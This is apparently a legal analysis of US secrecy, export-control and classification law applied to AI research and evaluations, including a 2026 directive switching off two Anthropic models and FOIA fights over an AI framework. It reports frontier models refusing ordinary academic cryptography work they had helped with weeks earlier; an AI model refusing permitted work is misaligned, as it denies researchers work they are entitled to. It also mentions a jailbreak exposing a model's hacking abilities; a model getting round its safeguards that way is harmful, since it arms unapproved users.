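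AI models complicate these rules because they can produce controlled information on request. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes how the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers. The testers asked straightforward questions about several kinds of defence equipment, without trying to defeat any safeguards. Every model produced information that the State Department's rules would probably control in at least one category. Nobody built the equipment to check the answers, so the tests do not show how useful the answers would be.

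Export rules generally exempt published information, but that exemption may not cover a model's answer that combines public facts into something nobody has published. Restricted Data raises the same problem, although information controlled under export rules would remain unclassified. The article argues that the developer is probably the legal exporter, even if a user tricked the model into answering. Developers also have to consider their own staff, since a foreign employee might obtain controlled information from an unreleased model that lacks safeguards.

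### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June 2026 applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, and led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration had earlier failed to persuade the company to pause the release. The administration appears to have acted because it feared that a jailbreak reported by Amazon could let unapproved users access Fable 5's hacking abilities.

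The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter was confidential but not a classification decision, and Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions the department cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

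The first provision fits the order badly because the letter covered foreigners from every country, including close allies, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A broader objection is that letting a foreign customer use Fable 5 is not a "release", although giving a foreign employee its weights probably would be. Within the United States, the rules on deemed exports apply only if someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner. A person who uses Fable 5 sends it a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

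The department could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a rival can train its own model on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers do this. But engineers can similarly sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules on deemed exports do not cover the finished program. That comparison favours Anthropic, although courts often defer to the government on national security and might accept that a frontier model is different.

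The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. It argued that using a model through the cloud is not a release, and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which a related law on economic sanctions protects from government control. The export statute exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so anyone challenging the directive has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

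Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of Claude when the directive was issued. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that some people suspected the two were connected, which the administration's allies denied. It also noted that the department acted before the classified testing process could have begun, so the directive was not based on a finding under that process.

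It is unclear how the directive ended. An official told Axios that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. If the directive's main purpose was to give the government time to secure its systems, neither of the cited provisions clearly covers that purpose.

### The three statutes compared

| | Atomic Energy Act | Invention Secrecy Act | Export controls |
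|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The information concerns a nuclear subject in the Act | A patent application that a defence agency considers harmful to disclose | A transfer of controlled technology abroad or to a foreign national |
| Reach | Anyone's information, including private work | The invention in the application and people who know of the order | Transfers to foreigners, while sharing among Americans stays legal |
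| Duration | Until the government declassifies the information | One year, renewable without limit, and longer in war or emergency | Until the government removes the control or grants a licence |
| Remedy | A proposal to declassify | A petition, an appeal and a claim for compensation | A licence application or a limited court challenge |

Suppose a company's AI model invents a better way to enrich uranium. Read literally, the Atomic Energy Act covers the method as soon as it exists. The government can impose a secrecy order only if the company applies for a patent, and export controls apply if the company wants to share the method with a foreigner.

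If the model instead finds a new way to break into computer networks, the Atomic Energy Act does not apply, and the company can avoid a secrecy order by not seeking a patent. Export controls may stop the company from sending the method privately to a foreign customer. But they generally stop applying once the company posts the method online for everyone, because they exempt published technology.

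## Constitutional limits on making private AI research secret

Because published research generally falls outside export controls, a government that wants to keep a private discovery secret has to stop its publication. In the United States, the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, makes this very difficult. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before publication, is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has never upheld one that stopped a publisher on national security grounds.

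### Proposals to restrict AI research

In early December 2026, the NSA was considering rules for cryptography research that uses AI, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive work, the agency might get a first look at significant findings, and companies might have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) called the agency's action a directive but noted that its legal authority was unclear.

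The NSA proposals are meant partly to keep the companies' methods from rivals. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The limits on customers are meant to prevent misuse by anyone with access to a model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies extreme risks from AI, has also made a proposal to prevent misuse. Its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of "algorithmic secrets", discoveries that make powerful models cheaper to train or give them new abilities.

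A later MIRI proposal is meant to slow AI development itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Better algorithms would let developers build more capable models within that limit, so the treaty would also restrict research that brings AI closer to superintelligence, defined as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. This goes beyond secrecy because it would forbid the research as well as its publication.

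### The Pentagon Papers

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that a judge had used to shut down a newspaper. The Court suggested a few exceptions to the rule against prior restraint, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

Forty years later, the New York Times and the Washington Post obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of American decisions on Vietnam. The government asked the courts to stop both newspapers from publishing it. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Its short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification, and all nine justices wrote separately.

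The best-known test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which Justice Byron White joined. Stewart was not convinced that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only two justices signed this opinion, so the test is not formally the court's holding, but lawyers often treat it as the standard.

The Pentagon Papers were classified and belonged to the government, but the Supreme Court still refused to block newspapers from publishing them. A private company's own research is usually neither classified nor government property, so the government would have a weaker case for blocking its publication. Several justices also stressed that Congress had not authorised such an order. But Justice White suggested that the government might still prosecute the newspapers after publication, so a publisher that defeats a prior restraint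 could still face criminal charges.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and in *United States v. Progressive* Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish it.

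Warren distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers in three ways. The Papers were historical, whereas the article contained technical details of a weapon. The Atomic Energy Act expressly let the government seek a court order. He also found a danger of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to building a hydrogen bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would restrict free speech, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear annihilation.

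The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, ending a restraint that had lasted about six months, and The Progressive published the article in November. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

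### The disputes over academic cryptography

Cryptography is the closest precedent for AI research because it is mostly mathematics, has both military and civilian uses, and advanced quickly outside government. In 1977, while university researchers were publishing new kinds of encryption, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that such papers might breach arms export rules.

In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two private inventions. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. Davida and his university protested publicly, and the government lifted his order in June and Nicolai's in October. Because both orders were lifted, no court ruled on whether they were constitutional.

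In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. That opinion did not bind the courts, but it is awkward for any later administration that wants to revive such restraints.

The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, a university association, recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers submitted papers, and the NSA seldom objected, but the practice faded as the field grew. An employer's cooperation also did not always keep a paper secret. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle at the NSA's request, but the activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online.

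The dispute moved to products in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. Castro (2026) recounts in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious weakness in the chip, and that the administration eventually abandoned the plan. Castro argues from this episode that independent researchers make government systems safer too, which is a good reason not to give the NSA control over who may look for flaws.

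The government also required licences to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and he sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write, to exchange ideas. They also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not get a prompt decision or a court review.

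The decision has little formal authority. Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind courts elsewhere in the country, and the court withdrew this one a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules in 2000, before any rehearing, and the larger panel never ruled.

The Sixth Circuit agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that courts should consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A company would therefore have a weaker case for publishing a working attack tool than for publishing a paper that explains the attack.

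Cryptographers in 1978 could work with paper and their own computers, but many now rely on models that a few companies control. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) reports that frontier models were refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. He warns that the NSA could win the next dispute "without firing a shot". A model's refusal may delay a paper as effectively as a government order would, but it leaves the researcher with no order to challenge.

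### How the cases apply to AI research

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025) examines what would happen if the government classified AI research. Alex Mark did most of the work, supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI, and an earlier version, *Governing AI R&D*, named both as authors. MIRI describes the paper as a starting point on a subject outside its expertise.

Mark argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models, because engineers write them in programming languages that other engineers can read, and discuss them much as cryptographers discussed Snuffle. He adds that the protection might be weaker for a company's commercial code, because Bernstein worked in an academic setting.

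Mark argues that weights are different because a model may have trillions of them, nobody discusses them one by one, and they instruct a machine. He compares them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to which the *Bernstein* court did not extend protection. Critics could answer that a language model's function is to produce language, so its function and its expression are hard to separate. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them. Even if the government could restrict the weights, it would need a separate justification for restricting a paper on how the company trained them.

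It probably matters little whether a person or a model made the discovery. Mark expects courts to treat a model's text as an extension of its user's speech. Even if they don't, a researcher who publishes a proof that a model found is still speaking.

According to Mark, classifying research would impose a prior restraint only when the government enforced the classification against someone who wanted to publish, as it tried to do with the Pentagon Papers. The government would then need hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was beyond doubt in 1979, but Mark wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated anything comparable for AI. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 give the government better evidence of one specific danger, but not of danger from AI research in general.

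Mark also concludes that no agency has the authority to run such a scheme. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim power over a matter of great economic or political importance. After *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its 2023 order on AI, is meant to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark doubts that it would support secrecy. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) similarly predicts that courts would quickly block a compulsory approval scheme for model releases if it had no plausible basis in statute.

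Congress could authorize the government to make private AI research secret, using the Atomic Energy Act as a model, but the statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. It would also be harder to enforce than the nuclear rules, because someone who learns a better training method needs only computers to use it, and these are much easier to get than the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for a bomb.

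Mark thinks licensing the release of models would be easier to defend than classifying research. A licensing law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal. He relies partly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. The case gives less support for restricting publication, because the court distinguished helping a terrorist group from independent speech.

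### Testing the three aims

The government's best case for blocking publication is that it would prevent misuse. Suppose a company wanted to publish a practical method for breaking the encryption that banks use, with working code, before the banks could replace it. Criminals could use the method the same day, so the harm would be nearly as direct as an attack on a troop ship after a newspaper printed its sailing date. A judge might well forbid publication for a limited time while the banks repaired their systems. The government's case would be much weaker against a paper that showed only that the encryption was less secure than people thought.

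Keeping methods from rivals is harder to justify under Stewart's test. Before a published training technique could harm the United States, a foreign laboratory would have to build a model with it, and that laboratory's government would have to use the model against the United States. Judge Warren accepted that helping another country move faster could be enough, but he was writing about the hydrogen bomb. The benefit of secrecy may also be short-lived. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI was only 90 days behind American AI, and the pause at Anthropic had already lasted nearly two months. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

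A restraint meant to slow dangerous development would be the most likely to fail. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Warren's approach gives this argument some support because he gave great weight to the size of the possible harm. But Stewart's test requires near certainty, and the harm from any one AI paper would depend on many later decisions by other people. Experts also disagree about how likely extinction is.

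Secrecy is also poorly suited to this aim, since a company barred from publishing a technique can still use it to build a more powerful model. A limit on the computing power used in training would slow the company more directly. It would probably also be easier to defend in court, because running a data centre is more conduct than speech. The treaty's restrictions on research would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, especially if they stopped researchers from discussing ideas.

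### National Security Decision Directive 189

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued on 21 September 1985, deals with government-funded research (White House, 1985). It followed a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, but that little of it came through universities and open scientific communication.

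Under the directive, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to proprietary research and product development. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the government must use classification, and the agency must consider whether to classify the work before it awards the grant. The policy is meant to prevent an agency from funding open research and then imposing informal secrecy when it dislikes the results.

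The Defense Department has reaffirmed the policy at least twice. In 2008 it told its agencies not to restrict access to unclassified fundamental research on security grounds, according to *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The department issued a nearly identical memorandum in 2010. FAS reported that this memorandum allowed restrictions required by federal statutes, so export controls can still apply. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, have since warned that controlled unclassified information has blurred the line between open and restricted research.

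No known public order revokes the directive, but the Trump administration's position on it is unclear. The directive is only presidential policy, so a later president can change it, and researchers probably can't enforce it in court.

Most research at AI companies falls outside the directive, because the companies pay for it and often keep the results to themselves. A university cryptographer with a federal grant is much closer to the case the directive was written for. If the NSA used its proposed rules to restrict the cryptographer's publications without classifying the work, the rules would be hard to reconcile with the directive. But the directive does not entitle the cryptographer to use a company's model.

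### What the government could do without a new law

The table lists the government's main options under the law as of December 2026. The forecasts are uncertain because courts have decided few of these cases.

| Measure | Likely outcome in court |
|---|---|
| Asking a company to pause or withhold research | Lawful if the company is free to refuse |
| Classifying research that the government produces, buys or commissions | Lawful if the research meets the conditions in Executive Order 13526 |
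| Imposing a secrecy order on a patent application | The statute allows it, but the constitutional question is largely untested |
| Requiring a licence to send unpublished technology abroad | Often lawful, but doubtful if the rule stops publication to everyone |
| Seeking a court order against publishing a working attack on encryption in use | Possible with strong evidence, but harder without a statute that authorises the order |
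| Requiring clearances for private research with no government involvement | Would probably fail without a new statute |
| Classifying a company's independent research under the executive order | Would probably fail |
| Forbidding anyone to publish advances in AI training | Would almost certainly fail |

The government often requires clearances for contractors' sensitive work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. A clearance requirement would severely affect staff. AI companies employ many foreign experts, who might need exemptions or have to leave the research. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified.

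The government's easiest option is to ask companies to keep their research secret, because the First Amendment limits officials but leaves companies free to keep their own secrets. Employees who have promised their company confidentiality usually have to follow its decision. OpenAI's Sam Altman has publicly supported the government's role, saying it "correctly has decided" to determine who sees sensitive cryptographic work and when.

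A government request can still be unlawful if it is really a threat. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech. An academic who lost access to a model might argue that the NSA did this by pressing the model's developer to refuse cryptographic work. The export directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 would help show that companies had reason to fear refusing the government. But the academic would have to prove that government pressure caused the restriction, and the developer could reply that it had its own reasons to prevent attacks on encryption. The deciding evidence is in private conversations between the companies and the NSA, some of which may be classified.

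## Who may see, publish or challenge classified evaluation results

The First Amendment strongly protects a company that wants to publish its own discovery, but gives much less protection to someone who has promised to keep the government's secrets. Suppose that on 1 October 2026 the NSA finds that a developer's unreleased model can take over a pump controller that many water companies use, and an official classifies the result as Secret for the default ten years. The controller's maker, the developer and the water companies would all want to know the result, but most of their staff would have no right to see it.

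### Who may read the result

Under Section 4.1 of Executive Order 13526, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (given them a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. An NSA analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies foreign radios therefore has no right to read about the pumps. Another agency that receives the result may share it with people who meet these conditions, unless the NSA has marked it as requiring permission.

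The usual nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. It also entitles the government to any money the signer earns from an unauthorised disclosure.

A company needs its own clearance before its staff can do classified work. Under the federal rules for contractors, an agency or an already cleared company must sponsor it and show a genuine need. Its senior managers need clearances, and the government checks whether foreigners own, control or influence the company. Several AI developers have raised money from Gulf investment funds, but a small foreign stake does not necessarily rule out a clearance. The developer also needs approved storage to keep the pump result on its premises, and an approved computer system to repeat the test there. A company without these can send cleared employees to read the result at a government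 office.

Foreign citizens normally cannot hold a clearance, so the person who knows a model best may be ineligible. An agency can occasionally give a foreign citizen limited access, up to the Secret level, for a skill it cannot find elsewhere.

### When the engineers have no clearance

The developer's engineers, who could train the model to refuse such attacks, and the maker's engineers, who could repair the controller, may be unable to read the result. Hickok (2026) warned in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that uncleared developers might not learn how the government had scored their models, and that many security specialists at infrastructure companies would not either.

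The simplest solution is to write an unclassified version. Under the order, classifiers should write for the lowest possible classification level whenever practicable. The NSA could tell the maker which part of the controller's software to check without mentioning the model or the test. This works if the secret is how the NSA found the flaw. But if the flaw itself is secret, any useful warning would reveal it, so an official has to declassify that part or leave the controller unrepaired.

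An agency can also brief a few people. In 2013 the FBI gave bank executives temporary clearances so that it could tell them about cyberattacks. But an executive who learns about the pumps from such a briefing is not allowed to explain the problem to the engineers who would fix it.

Section 4.2(b) lets an agency head disclose classified information in an emergency to people who are not eligible for access. The emergency must involve an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland, and the agency must disclose as little as possible to the fewest people possible. The information stays classified afterwards. The NSA could use this power if hackers were already inside a water company's network. The best time to repair a weakness is before anyone exploits it, but using the power would be harder to justify then.

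### Prepublication review

In 1977, former CIA officer Frank Snepp published a book about the fall of Saigon, breaking his promise to let the CIA review anything he wrote about the agency. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him give up his profits and submit any manuscripts about the agency for review for the rest of his life. The court ruled without hearing oral argument, and three justices dissented.

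Not everyone with a clearance has made Snepp's promise. Standard Form 312 requires signers to check with an official if they are unsure whether something is classified, but it does not impose a general duty to submit manuscripts. People with access to sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence material under tighter controls, sign a separate agreement that requires them to submit any writing related to this material. The agency has 30 working days to reply.

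An engineer who saw only the Secret result could therefore publish a paper on pump security without review if she was certain that none of it was classified. If she had also read a compartmented report on the NSA's technique, she would have to submit any paper that touched on the technique for review. Six weeks is a long delay in AI research, and the agency may then ask for changes.

### The criminal statutes

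Under section 793 of title 18 of the US Code, part of the Espionage Act, anyone who wilfully passes information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The section does not mention classification, but a document's classification serves mainly as evidence that the information was sensitive and that the accused knew it. The section applies to officials and contractors, and to outsiders who hold such information without authorisation, with no exception for journalists. The government has never convicted a news organisation under it, but Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to violate the Act.

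Section 798 is narrower and stricter than section 793. It covers classified information about codes, cryptographic equipment and the interception of communications, and it expressly forbids anyone from knowingly and wilfully publishing that information or disclosing it privately. The pump result would mostly fall under section 793. Section 798 applies much more clearly to the NSA's own analysis of the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026.

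Section 798 defines "classified" information as information that a US agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution on national security grounds. It omits the executive order's condition that the government own, produce or control the information. A prosecutor might try to use this omission against a company that published its own attack on a government cipher. The company would argue that an agency cannot designate information it has no power to classify, and would also rely on the First Amendment.

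### What a company may publish of its own tests

If the developer's uncleared staff had tested the model on the same kind of controller with their own problems, and it had succeeded, the company could normally publish that result even though the NSA's version is Secret. The best precedent is *United States v. Heine* (1945). Edmund Heine had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for a German company from magazines, books and conversations. An appeals court overturned his Espionage Act conviction because the armed forces had never tried to keep the information secret. A company's unpublished test differs somewhat from a magazine article, but the government did not keep it secret either.

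The company may not state in the paper that the NSA obtained the same result. A cleared employee who edits the draft to give more space to the pump controller may reveal what the NSA found without quoting it, so it is safest for the paper to be written by people who have not seen the classified result. If the company has a classified contract, the rules for contractors also forbid it to release even unclassified information about that contract without the agency's approval.

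Developers have already published reports with gaps of this kind. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and risks, that it does not publish the results of the tests on nuclear topics run by the Energy Department's weapons agency. To protect nuclear secrets, the agency gives the company only high-level figures and guidance. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model did include scores on nuclear questions, but the company had used only unclassified information and wrote that this limited its conclusions. Readers could see those scores, but they came from a weaker test than the one whose results Anthropic does not publish.

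### What state law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises those assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risks include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. These developers must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public does not see these summaries.

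A developer may redact its publications to protect national security, public safety, its trade secrets or its cybersecurity, or to comply with federal law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No federal official has to confirm that a national security redaction was necessary. The exception therefore covers both the Secret pump result and information that a company itself judges too dangerous to publish.

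SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer's own tests found little danger and a classified test found a great deal, publishing only the reassuring result might mislead readers, but mentioning the classified result would be a crime. The law excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, which may be enough to protect the developer. A careful company would publish its own result with a warning that other tests could reach a different conclusion, or leave out the reassurance.

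New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including on redactions. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither law requires a company to publish a test that the government ran for its own purposes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

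Some outside evaluators without clearance see much more than the public does. Until recently, however, most could only question a model and read its answers, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Two organisations, one of them Britain's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Such limited access can cause evaluators to miss dangerous abilities. Deeper access can expose a company's secrets, so the paper recommends nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts and records of who opened which file.

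Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October 2026 that the company had given six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

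These limits come from contracts. An evaluator who broke them could lose access or be sued, but would not go to prison for it. The company can also waive the limits at any time, whereas it could not release the NSA's pump result. METR's staff could read Anthropic's own tests of a model, but they could see the NSA's only if they had clearances and a need to know.

### A challenge from someone who holds the result

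A cleared engineer who thinks the pump result should not be Secret can challenge its classification under section 1.8 of the order. Such challenges are encouraged and even expected under the order, which forbids retribution and requires agencies to offer review by an impartial official or panel. The engineer must keep the result secret in the meantime. An uncleared colleague cannot use this procedure, even though that colleague may know more about pumps.

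According to the rules as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the engineer can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel if the agency does not reply within 120 days, or if it replies but does not decide an internal appeal within 90 days. For a challenge filed on 1 October 2026, the 120-day deadline would pass on 29 January 2027. The panel will not take the case if the information has been the subject of a Freedom of Information request or a declassification review in the past two years. A journalist's request could therefore block the engineer's appeal without either of them knowing about the other.

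People outside government can complain to ISOO, which supervises the classification system and must consider their complaints. Its director can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the executive order, though the agency can appeal to the president. This option is weaker because outsiders will struggle to complain convincingly about a document they have never seen.

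### Freedom of Information requests and Exemption 1

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold requested records that are "in fact properly classified" under an executive order. The agency must have followed both the order's procedures and its conditions, so a classification marking alone is not sufficient. The agency may also refuse to say whether a record exists if that fact is itself classified, so the NSA might decline to confirm that it had tested a particular model.

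The requester can sue, and the judge is supposed to decide the question afresh. But according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, judges usually defer to a sworn statement that gives a plausible and reasonably specific account of the harm. They sometimes refuse, as in 2019, when a federal judge in Washington ruled against the FBI because it had asserted harm to foreign relations without explaining how that harm would occur. Judges can also read the records privately, and are more willing to do so when the records are short.

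A requester can also argue that the information never belonged to the government. In a 2011 case, a court held that detainees' statements to interrogators were under government control because the government had exclusive authority over access to the documents. An agency might cite that decision to defend classifying a report from an AI company. The comparison is poor because the company still has its own copy and can show it to anyone.

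The main AI case so far concerns the unpublished framework for early access to covered models. Two groups are known to have asked for it. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a request by Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It also quoted another critic, Neil Chilson, who accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) to four agencies on 7 August and asked for an answer within the statutory 20 working days. In the papers for its September lawsuit, Protect Democracy (2026) quoted the National Cyber Director's office as saying that it would need longer.

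In September the parties agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused all of it, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) recounts from the government's letter and index:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by another statute), 5 (internal advice and privilege) |
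| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The claim of Exemption 1 for the framework is surprising, because an official told reporters in August that it was unclassified. Perhaps only some passages are classified, such as those that refer to the secret threshold. In that case the government would normally have to release the rest, unless another exemption covers it. Alternatively, the agency may have classified the document after the request arrived, which Section 1.7(d) of the order allows only document by document and with the personal involvement or direction of a senior official. A judge could ask which explanation is right.

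The letter also warns of "grave damage to national security", which matches neither the order's test for Secret ("serious damage") nor its test for Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"). That may be only careless drafting, but a court can ask the government to clarify the phrase.

The government says it derived the names of the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. This is a good argument for withholding the names under Exemption 4, but a weaker one for classifying them, because each company still controls its own list. The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. If the message and the release are connected, officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

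Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November. The framework is short enough for a judge to read in private, which helps Protect Democracy's case. But the group would have to overcome three exemptions to get the whole framework. Its request does not cover the benchmark or the threshold, and winning in full would not release any model's score.

Anyone may still file a Freedom of Information Act request for the benchmark's criteria or results, because an executive order cannot repeal the Act. Hickok therefore overstated the law in writing that Executive Order 14409 leaves no way to obtain them through such requests, though the claim has been close to true in practice.

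### Mandatory declassification review and the appeals panel

Section 3.5 of Executive Order 13526 also lets a person ask an agency to review a particular document and release whatever no longer needs protection. The request must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is difficult if the public does not know that a test took place. Intelligence agencies, including the NSA, need only accept requests from individual US citizens and permanent residents, so they can refuse requests from organisations and foreign researchers. The procedure does not cover information that is already the subject of a lawsuit, or records of White House staff who serve the current president.

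The agency has a year to make its first decision and 180 days to decide an internal appeal. Under the rule published on eCFR, the requester can go to the appeals panel after a final refusal or a missed deadline. The State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the president's national security adviser each have a member on the panel. Unlike a judge, the panel can decide for itself whether the information still needs protection. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would have a vote on an appeal about the pump result.

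The deadlines for appealing to the panel, known as ISCAP, are easy to miss. William Fernandes, who used the records-request site MuckRock, appealed to the FBI in August 2021 and heard nothing within 180 days. He then had 60 days, until about April 2022, to write to the panel. He wrote in December 2023, and the panel rejected his appeal as too late, although the FBI had also missed its deadline (ISCAP, 2023).

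In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting. According to ISOO, more than half arose because an agency had missed a deadline. Under a notice that ISOO (2026) issued on 17 August, the panel can now send a case back to an agency that never answered, and it will look for appeals that it can settle together with one ruling on a category of information. The notice also requires agencies to revise their classification guides to follow the panel's decisions.

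If the panel ruled that overall scores of obsolete models no longer need protection, every agency would have to change its classification guides, and nobody would have to contest each score separately. Sending a case back to the agency is less promising for requesters, because an agency that has already missed its one-year deadline gets another year.

For the pump result, a request filed on 1 October 2026 would reach the first deadline on 1 October 2027. If the NSA had not answered by then, and the panel sent the case back on the day it received an appeal, the NSA could have until about the end of October 2028 to make its first decision. An internal appeal could last until spring 2029, and only then would the panel consider the substance of the request. The model would be long out of date by that point, and the result would be useful mainly to historians unless water companies were still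 using the same controller. If they were, the NSA would have a good reason to keep the result secret.

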